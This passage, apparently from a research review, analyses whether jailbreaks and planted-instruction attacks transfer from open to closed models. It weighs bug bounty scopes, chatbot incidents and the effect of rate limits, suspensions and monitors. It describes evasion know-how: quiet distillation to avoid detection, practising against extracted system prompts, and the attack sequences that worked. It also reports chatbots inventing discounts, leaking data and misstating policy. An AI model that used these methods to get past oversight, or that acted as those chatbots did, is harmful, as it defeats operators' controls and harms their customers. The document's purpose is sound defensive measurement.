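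The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Zou and colleagues showed that some strings also work on some closed models, while Meade and colleagues showed that an attacker cannot rely on this. The published version of the Meade paper, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, describes the strings as "not consistently transferable", which fits the evidence better than its earlier title.

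A different attack had more success. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* reports a 100% success rate on every Claude model tested, using either a transferred attack or an option in Anthropic's API. It also stresses that different models are vulnerable to different prompt templates, so an attacker may have to adapt an attack that worked on one model before using it on another.

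### What predicts transfer

Zou and colleagues suspected that their strings worked well on GPT models because Vicuna's makers had trained it on ChatGPT's replies. A model trained on another's output might also acquire some of that model's weaknesses. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the strings also worked on Claude 1 and PaLM 2.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested the idea more directly on 20 open models. They looked at internal representations, the numbers a model computes as it reads a text. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they found the 100 other prompts that a model represents most similarly. If G₁ and G₂ are the sets of neighbouring pairs for two models, the similarity of the models is

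|G₁ ∩ G₂| / |G₁ ∪ G₂|

or the number of pairs that both models treat as neighbours, divided by the number that at least one does.

They then ran 33 known jailbreaks on 313 harmful requests, collected ten replies per prompt from each model, and compared all 380 ordered pairs of models. Jailbreaks that worked reliably on one model were more likely to succeed on another if the two were similar. No highly similar pair showed weak transfer. Some dissimilar pairs also showed strong transfer, so defenders can take little reassurance from low similarity.

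An attacker can also make a practice model more similar to the target through distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's replies. Angell and colleagues trained three open models on other models' answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. For one pair, Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 2.5 14B, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs, attacks made on the imitating model after training worked better on the model it had imitated than attacks made before training.

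The attacker sends the target no harmful request until the attack is ready, so until then a system that looks for suspicious messages would find only 52,000 ordinary questions. A limit on the number of messages would still hinder the attacker, unless the attacker could buy the answers from the model's developer. Angell and colleagues attacked only open models, so they did not show that the method works on a closed one.

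Attacks can also transfer better in one direction than the other. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that suffixes made on Llama 3.2, the more thoroughly safety-trained of two models, transferred better to Qwen than Qwen's did to Llama. An attack that gets past a strong refusal will often get past a weak one. Attacks developed on open models may therefore work less well on closed ones, if the open models are easier to break.

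More practice can even make transfer worse. When Zou and colleagues ran their search for longer, the strings kept fitting the practice models better but eventually succeeded less often on closed models. Partway through practice on an easy model, Wen and colleagues' trained attacker occasionally found methods that worked on a harder one, but it transferred poorly once it had finished practising. Someone with unlimited offline attempts therefore still needs a few on the real target to find out when to stop practising.

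### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

Wen and colleagues' attacker, a version of Llama 3.1 8B, tried to plant instructions that would make an agent use a tool its user had not asked for. The targets included GPT-5, which OpenAI had trained to follow an instruction hierarchy. Each row below is an attacker trained on a different model, and each figure is the share of 100 test cases in which its single attempt succeeded:

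| Practised on | GPT-4o | GPT-5 Mini | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (open) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Meta-SecAlign 8B (open) | 11% | 1% | 0% | 4% | 36% | 11% |
| GPT-4o (closed) | 98% | 7% | 1% | 56% | 0% | 38% |
| GPT-5 Mini (closed) | 5% | 92% | 0% | 4% | 7% | 2% |

The attackers in the last three rows also practised on Llama 3.1 8B, which gave them some early successes to learn from.

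An attacker that practiced on ordinary Llama succeeded every time against Llama itself, but the practice barely helped it against closed models. Practicing on Meta-SecAlign 8B, an open model hardened against planted instructions, helped more, especially against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Wen and colleagues also report 72% success on GPT-5, but they had trained that attacker against both GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini. No attacker trained without GPT-5 succeeded on it more than 1% of the time. Even the one that succeeded on GPT-5 Mini 92% of the time never succeeded on GPT-5, so results on a smaller model can be a poor guide to results on a larger one from the same company.

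*Heads of Security* (2026) applies the same training method to newer models. Its attackers trained against OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, which also has instruction-hierarchy training, or against one of two versions of it hardened against planted instructions. They were then tested on a closed model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Over five runs on 100 test cases, the attacker trained against the ordinary open model succeeded on Luna 1.0% of the time, and those trained against the hardened versions succeeded 5.8% and 5.6% of the time. An attacker trained directly against Luna succeeded 36.0% of the time.

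Attacks transferred easily in the opposite direction. The attacker trained on Luna succeeded 86.8% of the time on GPT-OSS-20B and 76% of the time on Llama 3.3 70B.

Success rates of 1.0% and 5.8% are low, but they are for a single attempt, and a patient attacker can make more. Under the limits for repeated attempts given earlier, an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts at each case would succeed on 1.0% to 18% of cases at the lower rate and 5.8% to 70% at the higher one. Those ranges are too wide to show whether the practice was worth the effort. Repeating each attack 20 times and publishing the results for each case would narrow them.

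### Transfer between strong models

The strongest recent transfer results come from attackers trained on closed models. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that an attacker trained directly on GPT-5.6 Terra learned nothing because it had no successful attempts to learn from. They therefore trained the attacker on GPT-5 Nano, then GPT-5.6 Luna, then Terra. It then succeeded on Terra in 18.3% of single attempts and in 45.0% of cases within ten attempts.

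They then turned the same attacker, without further training, on six models it had never met. The 560 test cases came from AgentDyn, a benchmark of planted instructions. The fixed attack in the first column of figures is the benchmark's standard template, which had one attempt per case:

| Target | Fixed attack | Trained attacker, one attempt | Trained attacker, within ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.0% | 71.4% | 95.4% |
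| Qwen 3.6 27B with added defence | 3.6% | 49.0% | 87.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.0% | 21.4% | 47.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 0.0% | 14.2% | 35.5% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0.0% | 7.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.0% | 6.6% | 21.8% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against five of the six models. The trained attacker was trained on Terra and not on any of these six, yet it did slightly better on GPT-6 Luna than on Terra. Adding transferred attacks like these to a static test set would take a laboratory little effort and make the set much harder to pass.

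An attacker trained on one version of a model can also work on a newer version. Yin and colleagues trained the attacker further on Muse Spark 1.2 until it succeeded in 82.3% of cases within ten attempts. The same attacker still succeeded in 73.9% of cases on Muse Spark 1.3, a newer version that Meta says resists planted instructions better.

The attacker's success depended heavily on the order of practice models. When it started with GPT-5 Nano, it succeeded on Luna within ten attempts 87.5% of the time, compared with 1.4% when it started with GPT-4o Mini. Going straight from GPT-5 Nano to Terra gave a 1.6% success rate on Terra. Every model in the successful sequence was closed, and Yin and colleagues reached them through OpenAI's paid interface, so OpenAI could have seen the practice. It is unclear whether a sequence of open models would be enough. That would be worth testing, since open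 models are now only some months behind the best closed ones.

### Readable attacks and strings of odd characters

One might expect readable attacks to transfer better, because a persuasive sentence means much the same thing to any model, while an optimised string can exploit quirks in how one model processes particular characters.

Wen and colleagues' results partly support this. The optimised strings they tried succeeded in at most 3% of cases on GPT-4o Mini and 1% on GPT-4o. Readable attacks developed on Meta-SecAlign 8B succeeded in 41% and 11% of cases, respectively, but equally readable attacks developed on ordinary Llama succeeded in only 2% and 0%. The model used to develop the attacks seems to have mattered more than their readability.

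The comparison also puts the strings at a slight disadvantage. *Learning to Inject* (2026) explains that the search used to find them aims for a reply that begins by agreeing, whereas a planted instruction has to produce a correctly formed tool call. Strings optimised on Qwen 3 4B succeeded against that same model only 23.0% of the time, compared with 11.2% for simply stating the instruction.

Readable attacks have a clearer advantage against filters. In Wen and colleagues' test, a filter that looks for improbable text flagged 85% of the optimised strings and none of the trained attacker's messages. Such a filter gives operators some protection against the 2023 method of optimising strings, but very little against the newer trained attacker.

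Attacks that people devise can also fail to transfer. Dziemian and colleagues released 95 attacks from their contest that had worked on a Qwen model but on none of the closed models. They chose these attacks because they had failed to transfer, so we can't use the number to estimate how common such failures are.

### Rules the attacker has not seen

The studies by Zou, Meade, Angell and their colleagues tested refusals of harmful requests. Wen and colleagues, Yin and colleagues and *Heads of Security* tested planted instructions. None tested whether a user can practise breaking an operator's rule on an open model and then break it on a closed one. This case matters most to the tutor's operator, but researchers have hardly studied it.

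The closest evidence comes from *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, in which contestants got models to violate policies. But the contestants had attacked those models directly, so we can learn little from the result about whether attacks developed on open-weight models work on closed ones.

Operators' rules are probably harder to practise against than trained refusals. Developers train their models to refuse similar kinds of harmful request, so a downloaded model already contains something like the target's refusal. But the tutor's rule exists only in its system prompt, so a pupil who wants to practise has to guess that prompt, and an attack that works on the guessed prompt may fail against the real one. The IH-Benchmark results showed that the wording of a rule can make a large difference. The operator may also run a separate filter that the pupil cannot copy.

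Yin and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how an unfamiliar setting affects an attack. Their attacker had practised only on tasks involving GitHub. On GPT-6 Luna, it succeeded within ten attempts in 80.0% of GitHub cases, 47.0% of daily-life cases and 15.0% of shopping cases. The shopping cases were also the hardest on Terra, so part of the drop probably reflects their difficulty. On DeepSeek V4 Flash, it succeeded in more than 94% of cases in all three settings. A change of setting seems to protect a strong model more than a weak one, and the same may be true of a change of rule.

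Keeping a system prompt secret helps less when operators use the same wording. A company that sells tutors to hundreds of schools may give them all one system prompt, and small businesses may copy a recommended paragraph from a developer's guide. Once somebody has extracted that text from one product, anyone can give it to a downloaded model and practise against the exact rule, so an attack that works there only has to transfer to the closed model.

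Some attacks may not depend much on the rule's wording. Wen and colleagues found that their attacker tended to settle on one fixed frame to place around any instruction. If a similar frame worked against operators' rules, a pupil would not have to guess the system prompt accurately. A laboratory could check this fairly cheaply with the IH-Challenge tasks, by training an attacker on GPT-OSS-20B with one set of rules and testing it on a closed model with another.

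## When a broken rule affects only the attacker's own session

Persistent attackers break many rules that look secure in a fixed test, but a broken rule doesn't always hurt anyone. Suppose a customer spends an hour getting a shop's chatbot to write a poem, even though its operator told it to discuss only the shop's products. The customer gets what they wanted, nobody else sees the poem, and the shop loses a little computing time.

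If most successful attacks affect only the attacker's own session, adaptive attackers hardly matter. They know they are making the bot misbehave, and they could quickly get the same output, such as a poem, from another chatbot. The real risk is to customers who ask an ordinary question and get a reply that breaks the operator's rules. A fixed test with realistic requests measures that risk fairly well, so on this view its score matters more than the results of adaptive attacks.

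Chatbot suppliers have made this own-session argument themselves. After a user got a car dealer's chatbot to agree to sell a Chevrolet Tahoe for $1, the supplier, Fullpath, counted about 3,000 attempts to "hack" the bot and said most had failed. Cut the SaaS's *Chatbot Case Study* quotes Fullpath's chief executive as saying that "normal shoppers" don't do this, and that most people ask about things like brake lights and service appointments. Fullpath had an interest in playing down the incident, but its description of ordinary customers is believable.

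### What bug bounties leave out

Microsoft, Google and OpenAI make a similar distinction when they decide which flaws to pay outside researchers for finding. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, last revised in April 2026, offers $250 to $30,000 for a security flaw in the Copilot assistant. It typically pays nothing for prompt injections with no security impact on "users other than the attacker" or for leaks of the system prompt. When Microsoft (2023) introduced the underlying categories, it explained that it usually marks a scenario as out of scope because the impact is limited to the attacker, as with a manipulated reply that nobody else sees.

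Microsoft's severity table for AI systems gives an example of prompt injection in which an untrusted instruction contradicts the system prompt and wrongly takes priority over it. This is the failure a conflict test checks for. Microsoft rates the failure as critical if the attacker can take another user's data without that user doing anything, and as important if the user first has to click on something. If the attacker can only change what the model writes, Microsoft calls the result a "content-related issue" and assesses it separately.

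Google (2023) excluded jailbreaks that produce forbidden or false content "in your own session", and repeated the exclusion in its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*. In October 2025 it moved AI flaws into a dedicated programme. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the new programme also excludes jailbreaks and prompt injections, but Google pays its top reward for attacks that change a victim's account or data. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*, however, lists prompt injections among the flaws the programme covers. Both accounts can be true if Google pays for a prompt injection only when it affects somebody else.

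OpenAI started a bounty for safety problems in March 2026 and also excluded jailbreaks (OpenAI, 2026). The bounty doesn't cover ways around the content policy "without demonstrable safety or abuse impact", such as making a model use rude language or repeat information anyone could find with a search engine. It does pay for planted instructions that hijack a victim's agent, if they work at least half the time. In November 2026, OpenAI raised the rewards in its separate security programme to as much as $172,000 for an exceptional finding (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

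These rules support the own-session argument less than they first appear to, because an out-of-scope attack can still be harmful. Microsoft's Copilot list, for example, also excludes denial-of-service attacks, which can make a service unavailable to everyone. Bounties work best for flaws that an engineer can reproduce and patch, and Google's stated reason for sending jailbreaks elsewhere is largely practical. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) explains that the feedback button inside a product records the context and model version, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model.

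OpenAI's 50% threshold is also a way of sorting reports, and it is a poor guide to harm. If 1,000 agents read a planted instruction and it hijacked 20% of them, about 200 people would have a hijacked agent, but the attack would not qualify.

The larger problem is that these programmes mainly protect the companies and the users of their products. Their rules hardly cover losses to a school that builds a tutor on someone else's model. When Microsoft ran a bounty for its business version of Copilot in early 2026, it excluded flaws in agents that customers had designed insecurely. An operator therefore has to decide which broken rules would harm it.

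### Dangerous content and secrets

Some replies can do harm after the chat ends. Only the person typing sees them, but that person could use them to hurt others or pass them on. OpenAI doesn't pay for ordinary jailbreaks, but its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that made the model answer all five biological safety questions without triggering moderation. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent, extended it to GPT-5.6 and doubled the reward.

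This is a strong reply for a developer, whose safety rules have to hold against everyone who uses the model. It is weak for operators such as a shop or a school, because few of them write rules about information that is both dangerous and hard to find elsewhere.

Leaked secrets are a more common problem for operators. In *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot*, Willison points to a leaked Copilot system prompt among the materials for a 2024 conference talk. The prompt included a rule against discussing its instructions. Once such a prompt is public, the model can't make it secret again by refusing later requests.

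How much a leaked system prompt matters depends on what it contains. Microsoft's severity table puts system prompt extraction out of scope no matter how confidential the prompt is, while Google's 2023 rules made an exception for prompts that contain sensitive information. TecnetOne, a security vendor, describes a dispute in which the engineer John Russell reported four issues in Copilot, including prompt injection that exposed the system prompt, and Microsoft replied that none met its criteria for a vulnerability.

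Microsoft's position is reasonable for a prompt that contains only house rules, although a leaked prompt does let attackers practise offline against the exact wording. It is less reasonable when the prompt contains supplier prices or an answer key. An operator can limit the damage from a leaked password by changing it, but people who have seen a price list will still know the prices.

### Free use and promises

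Operators pay for the computing their chatbots use, so a shop's bot that writes poems and code on request is giving away a service. Each person's requests cost little. Each IH-Benchmark scenario cost roughly 0.6 cents to run on GPT 5.4. An operator could ignore an occasional poem but might notice thousands of people using the bot as a free programming assistant. A daily message limit would cap the bill whether or not the model kept to its topic.

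A broken rule can cost a business more when its chatbot promises a customer something. In February 2026, the owner of a small British online shop wrote on Reddit that a customer had spent an hour talking the shop's chatbot into a discount. dev.ua quotes the owner as saying that the bot had worked well for over six months. The customer got it talking about percentages and pretended to be impressed. The bot then invented a code for 25% off and later raised the discount to 80%. The checkout rejected the code, so the customer paid a deposit on an order worth thousands of pounds, put the code in the order comments and threatened to sue if the goods didn't arrive. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit.

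In *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, Hinojosa argues that businesses should generally be bound by what their chatbots promise. The argument rests on apparent authority, a legal doctrine under which a business is bound by its agent's deal if the business led a reasonable customer to believe that the agent could make it. Hinojosa accepts that the customer's behaviour made the shop's case easier to resolve. Someone who spends an hour pushing a bot towards an absurd price will find it hard to claim that they reasonably relied on the result.

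The best-known ruling against a company over its chatbot involved no attack. Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers, and it gave him wrong information about when to apply. A Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies*. In Germany, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm held a medical practice liable for misleading commercial statements its chatbot made to consumers, and refused to treat the chatbot as a third party. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) discusses both decisions.

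Many people want the law to hold companies responsible for what their chatbots do. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) argues that courts should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. The head of Utah's consumer protection division warns in KSL's *What is a company's obligation when AI chatbot makes a promise* that "the chatbot did it" will not excuse deceptive practices.

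Courts don't enforce everything a chatbot offers, however. *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay* (Li, 2026) describes a case in China in which a chatbot gave a user the wrong location for a university campus, then offered 100,000 yuan to prove it was right. The Hangzhou Internet Court found that the offer did not express legal intent and that the developer was not liable. The defendant ran a general AI platform, and a court might treat a shop's bot quoting the shop's own prices differently.

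So far, the legal risk comes mainly from customers who ask honest questions, which supports the own-session argument. An operator worried about being held to its bot's promises should first test how often the bot misstates policies to people who aren't trying to trick it. Attackers still take up the operator's time, as the British shop found, and a court might side with an attacker whose conversation looked innocent.

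When a bot has real power over prices, a broken rule can affect more than the attacker's own session. Nibble's chatbot haggles with customers on behalf of shops. After one customer posted about failing to get a mattress for £500, other people tried to trick the bot into a bargain. Nibble's co-founder told Fortune (2024) that none of them succeeded. If one had, the shop could have lost money on the sale, and more if others copied the method.

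A private chat can also harm the operator through bad publicity. In January 2024, the delivery company DPD's chatbot insulted the company in a conversation with a customer, and the exchange spread online (Fortune, 2024). One embarrassing reply can reach far more people than the bot serves in a month. This risk is hard to estimate because it depends on what people find funny. It has probably shrunk since 2024, because silly chatbot replies are no longer news.

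### Tools, memory and practice

The own-session argument fails most clearly when a chatbot can act on systems that other people share. For *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025), the security company Tenable built a test travel agent with Microsoft's tools and attacked it through the chat. The agent leaked credit card data and booked a trip for $0. In a real deployment, the attacker would have been the only person in the conversation, but the cards would have belonged to other customers and the travel company would have paid for the trip. Tenable sells security products and designed the agent itself, so the test shows what can happen but not how often real agents are this exposed.

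In the British shop, by contrast, the model's own restraint failed and the chatbot wrote a discount code, but limits in ordinary software kept it from making the checkout accept the code. Its false promise led to an argument instead of an automatic loss.

Memory can carry an attack into later conversations. Microsoft found more than 50 prompts, from 31 companies in 14 industries, hidden behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. When a user clicks a button, the hidden prompt is meant to store an instruction in their assistant's memory, such as to recommend that company first. The user may then get biased advice weeks later without knowing why. This is prompt injection by an outsider, and the victim is the person who clicked. A user who deliberately fills their own assistant's memory with nonsense, however, affects only themselves, unless they share the account. Memory therefore weakens the argument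 that attackers affect only their own sessions mostly for products where people share an assistant, such as a family tablet or a classroom account.

An attacker can also use a private session to prepare an attack on others. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* describes how the security firm Varonis questioned Copilot about itself and used what it learned to work out how an attacker could extract other users' data. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw. The early questions would have looked like harmless curiosity, and a programme that pays only for demonstrated harm to others would have paid nothing until the attack was complete.

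This reply is easy to apply too broadly. Getting a poem out of a shop's bot teaches an attacker little about stealing data from it, and someone who wants to practise can often use a downloaded model instead. The reply justifies investigating private sessions in which the model reveals how it handles data or tools, but it gives little reason to treat every broken topic rule as a security failure.

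### How losses add up

Whether an operator should worry about adaptive attackers depends on how losses build up when a rule breaks repeatedly. Three common kinds of rule differ in this respect:

| Kind of rule | Example | How losses grow | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | Do not reveal next week's exam questions | Nearly all of the loss comes with the first break | Time to first break |
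| Tone or topic | Discuss only the shop's products | Each broken session adds a little | Expected number of broken sessions |
| Tool permission | Give no refund without a manager's approval | One break can cost more than thousands of others | Worst action the tool allows |

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 sessions a day and breaks its rule about staying on topic in 0.05% of them. The operator can expect about 15 off-topic conversations in a 30-day month and would probably be very happy with that. The expected number is the sum of the chances of a break in each session, so it stays the same even if the breaks are connected, for example because one person causes all 15 in an afternoon.

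The same rate would be disastrous for a secret. If the sessions are independent and equally risky, the first leak comes after two days on average, and the chance of at least one within a week is

1 − (1 − 0.0005)⁷⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 97%

Halving the failure rate would only double the average wait, to four days. Whether the breaks cluster does matter here, because a secret lasts longer if most sessions carry almost no risk. The operator needs to know how long the secret would last against the most capable people likely to want it. Changing the secret often, or keeping it out of the prompt, will usually help more than a better model.

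The expected loss from a refund tool depends on the size of each refund as well as the failure rate. With one wrongful refund every two days, a limit of $20 per refund would keep the average loss to at most $10 a day. A limit of $5,000 would allow an average loss of $2,500 a day, and an attacker who can choose the amount will presumably ask for the maximum. The average is also misleading when failures are rare, because a single transfer might ruin a small business. The operator should first ask what would happen if the model did everything an attacker wanted, then remove any permission that would lead to an unacceptable result.

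A real rule can fit more than one row of the table. A tone rule is more like a rule protecting a secret if one screenshot could embarrass the company, because the first break may do most of the damage. A rule against offering discounts is only a topic rule if the discount codes don't work, but if the checkout accepts them, breaking the rule affects more than the attacker's session.

### When the rule protects the person who breaks it

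The maths tutor's ban on final answers looks like a topic rule. A pupil who gets the solution to x² + 2x + 1 = 0 sees it in their own chat, and no other user loses anything. This would be out of scope by the bounty programmes' reasoning.

But the school gave the tutor this rule for the pupil's sake. The own-session argument assumes that people who get what they asked for are not worse off, yet a pupil who copies the answer may miss the practice that the exercise was meant to provide. A security team has a reason to prioritize other problems when "the impact is limited to the attacker", but here the attacker is a pupil, whom the school is responsible for.

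The tutor's failure does less harm because the pupil could get the same answer from a calculator or another chatbot. OpenAI uses similar reasoning when it excludes information that is easy to find. Some harm remains, because a pupil who wouldn't have bothered to look elsewhere may still ask the tutor a second time. The school also chose this product over an ordinary chatbot because it was supposed to withhold answers.

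Counting is still the right approach for this rule, but the school should choose carefully what to count. If the tutor gives away 200 answers in a term, 200 pupils could have received one each, or two pupils who no longer do their own homework could have received 100 each. The expected number of broken sessions is the same in both cases, but the second is probably worse for learning, and persistent attackers are its most likely cause. A school could measure the share of pupils who regularly get answers, but a fixed test cannot estimate that share without some knowledge of how often pupils try again.

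Other rules for the same tutor need different measures. If its system prompt contains the answers to next week's exam, one successful pupil can send them to the whole class, so the test should measure whether the answers stay secret until the exam. If the tutor can change marks in the school's records, a single success could harm other pupils, so the school should restrict that permission in code. A rule against discussing methods of self-harm protects the user from far worse than a missed exercise. The pupil who gets around that rule may be the one most at risk, so the school has to care about even a single success.

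The own-session argument is sound for rules about tone, topic and free use if the users are adults who know what they are doing, publicity would do little damage, and a broken rule exposes nothing confidential and gives no control over shared systems or money. For such a rule, an operator can reasonably rely on a fixed test with realistic requests and do little testing with adaptive attackers. The argument fails for secrets, dangerous content and tools that affect other people, and for rules that protect users from their own requests, such as the tutor's ban on answers.

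## Estimating rule-breaking in a deployed chatbot from laboratory scores

Suppose a group of schools about to launch the maths tutor wants to know how many times it will give away an answer in one term. The schools have its score on a fixed test and some results from paid attackers. Neither is enough alone, because pupils who ask once, pupils who keep trying and pupils who paste in a friend's prompt succeed at very different rates. The schools can get a better estimate by working out the number for each group separately and adding them up.

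### Adding up the broken sessions

Let N be the number of sessions in which an ordinary request conflicts with the operator's rule, and f the failure rate on a fixed test. Let M be the number of persistent users and s the share of them who succeed. Let C be the number of times people try a copied attack before somebody fixes the weakness, and r the share of those attempts that work. The expected number of broken sessions is

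B = Nf + Ms + Cr

All the inputs in this example are assumptions:

| Source | Assumed number | Assumed rate | Expected broken sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conflicts | 20,000 | 1% | 200 |
| Persistent users | 2,000 | 11.7% | 234 |
| Copied attempts | 5,000 | 50% | 2,500 |
| Total | | | 2,934 |

The rates have some basis in experiments, but the numbers of conflicts, users and copied attempts are invented. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 Mini-R scored 0.99 on both versions of Tutor Jailbreak, which gives the 1% failure rate. Paid workers got GPT-5 Mini-R to break its rules in 11.7% of tasks. In one contest, about half of the successful attacks worked again on the same model.

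The estimate counts each successful persistent user once, but a pupil who has found a working message will probably use it again. If each of the 234 reused their message ten times and it worked half the time, they would add 1,170 broken sessions. This reuse belongs with the copied attempts, because a reused message affects the total in the same way whether the pupil wrote it or got it from a friend.

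The chance of at least one break needs a separate calculation. If sessions and users are independent, the chance before any copying starts is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ(1 − s)ᴹ

Here P is practically 100%, so the tutor will almost certainly give away at least one answer in 500 ordinary conflicts. P matters little when each break does only a little harm, but it is the main result when the rule protects a secret. If 25 people tried to extract next week's exam questions and each had an independent 11.7% chance of succeeding, the probability of a leak would be about 96%.

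Both calculations can mislead an operator who cares about a single rule, because the 11.7% is an average over many kinds of rule. If nearly everyone could break some of them and nobody could break the rest, 2,000 persistent pupils would produce either about 2,000 broken sessions or none, depending on the rule. An estimate of 234 would then be wrong for every operator, even though it would be right on average across many of them. The schools can find out which case they are in only by testing the tutor's own rule.

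### Which input matters most

The next table varies one input at a time. For persistent users, the low success rate is 7.1% (GPT-5 Mini-R with a monitor) and the high rate is 36.2% (the original GPT-5 Mini). Both come from OpenAI's tests with paid workers.

| Input changed | Low value | Total breaks | High value | Total breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conflicts | 5,000 | 2,784 | 100,000 | 3,734 |
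| Failure rate in ordinary conflicts | 0.2% | 2,774 | 5% | 3,734 |
| Persistent users | 200 | 2,723 | 10,000 | 3,870 |
| Success rate of persistent users | 7.1% | 2,842 | 36.2% | 3,424 |
| Copied attempts | 200 | 534 | 20,000 | 10,434 |
| Success rate of copied attempts | 1% | 484 | 90% | 4,934 |

Raising the fixed-test failure rate from 1% to 5% adds 800 broken sessions, or about a quarter of the total. Raising the number of copied attempts from 200 to 20,000 makes the total almost 20 times as large. Copied attacks account for more than half of all breaks once pupils make more than 868 copied attempts.

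This depends on people having a reason to share. Customers of a clinic's booking chatbot might have none, so C could be close to zero. In that case, ordinary conflicts and persistent users would contribute about equally, and the fixed-test score would matter much more.

Copying also requires somebody to find a working attack first. If only one pupil in 10,000 could find one, 2,000 persistent pupils would have an 18% chance of producing an attack to copy, and the expected number of copied breaks would fall from 2,500 to about 450. If one in 1,000 could, the chance would be 86%. Better resistance therefore does little to prevent copying until the tutor is very hard to break.

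### How much real traffic is hostile

The number of persistent users is hard to know before launch. In the survey of chatbot users described earlier, about a quarter had tried a jailbreak, but that includes anyone who had ever tried, and far fewer people would make 50 attempts to jailbreak a maths tutor. If 5% of the 8,000 pupils (400) did, the tutor would break the rule in about 47 sessions, compared with 234 if a quarter (2,000) did.

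Data from safety filters give another rough indication. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early finding that more than 95% of sessions with its Fable 5 model involved no fallback. A fallback happens when a safety classifier sends a request to a different model. Fewer than 5% of sessions therefore set off a classifier, but the share that were hostile could be lower or higher. Interconnects describes the filters as apparently quite sensitive, so some of the flagged sessions were presumably harmless. The filters also mainly target dangerous cybersecurity and biology requests, so they would not flag a pupil's demand for the solution to an equation.

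After launch, the schools could label a random sample of conversations. If 20 out of 2,000 showed persistent attempts, the true share would probably be between 0.6% and 1.5%. The sample has to be random because conversations chosen by a monitor would leave out the attacks that the monitor misses. The labels should also distinguish pupils who ask twice out of impatience from those who keep changing their approach, since the 11.7% applies only to the second group.

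### What limits attackers in deployment

Limiting the number of messages reduces rule-breaking when attackers need many attempts. VentureBeat reports results from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report its developer published with the model. When the model operated a computer through its screen, planted instructions succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Allowing only one attempt would have prevented more than three-quarters of the attacks that succeeded within 200.

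For the tutor, the gain would be smaller. The paid workers' attempts on GPT-5 Mini-R succeeded about 0.4% of the time, so ten independent attempts would give a success rate of roughly 4%. A firm limit of ten attempts would cut rule breaks by persistent users from 234 to about 78, which is only 5% of the overall total. The limit would hardly affect a copied prompt that works half the time, since it needs two messages on average. A daily limit would be less effective than a firm one, because pupils could try again the next day.

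Suspending accounts has a similar bias. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failed attempt leads to a suspension with probability d. Someone who never gives up succeeds before losing the account with probability

p / [p + (1 − p)d]

If each failed attempt has a 5% chance of getting a pupil suspended, a pupil whose guesses work 0.4% of the time has only a 7% chance of succeeding before suspension. A pupil with a copied prompt that works half the time has a 95% chance. Suspensions therefore stop people who are searching for a weakness much more often than people who already know one. They work better in schools, which issue the accounts, than on a public website where anyone can open another account.

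The rarer hostile messages are, the larger the share of a monitor's flags that will be wrong. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of hostile messages and 1% of harmless ones. If 1% of messages are hostile, just under half of the flags are correct. If 0.1% are hostile, only about 8% are. At that rate, suspending pupils after a single flag would mostly punish those who had done nothing wrong.

OpenAI describes a milder response in its account of GPT-6 Astra's safeguards against cybersecurity misuse. It says it treats accounts it considers higher risk more conservatively, and that it has improved how the safeguards handle context across conversations, which should make it less useful for an attacker to keep starting new chats. OpenAI has also trained Astra itself to adjust its behaviour for users flagged as potentially high risk. Neither description quantifies an effect that the schools could include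 in their estimate.

### What a monitor changes

The most detailed measurements of monitoring come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September 2026. Gray Swan, the company behind the agent contests, ran an automated attacker called Shade on 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Gray Swan then repeated the test with "probes", which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. It also ran a newer version of Shade that it had trained for longer and on more varied attacks.

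| Attacker and measure | Without probes | With probes |
|---|---|---|
| Older Shade, share of attempts | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Older Shade, scenarios broken at least once | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Newer Shade, share of attempts | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Newer Shade, scenarios broken at least once | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |

The probes reduced successful attempts by about 78% against both attackers. An operator who counts broken sessions would value that highly. But the newer attacker still broke 36 of the 40 scenarios at least once, so the probes would have done little to protect a secret from it.

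The version of a safeguard can matter as much as whether there is one. In a browser test, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment against Claude Opus 4.5. The attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone, 7.6% with the older safeguards and 1.4% with the improved ones. A result reported only as "with safeguards" could be either 7.6% or 1.4%.

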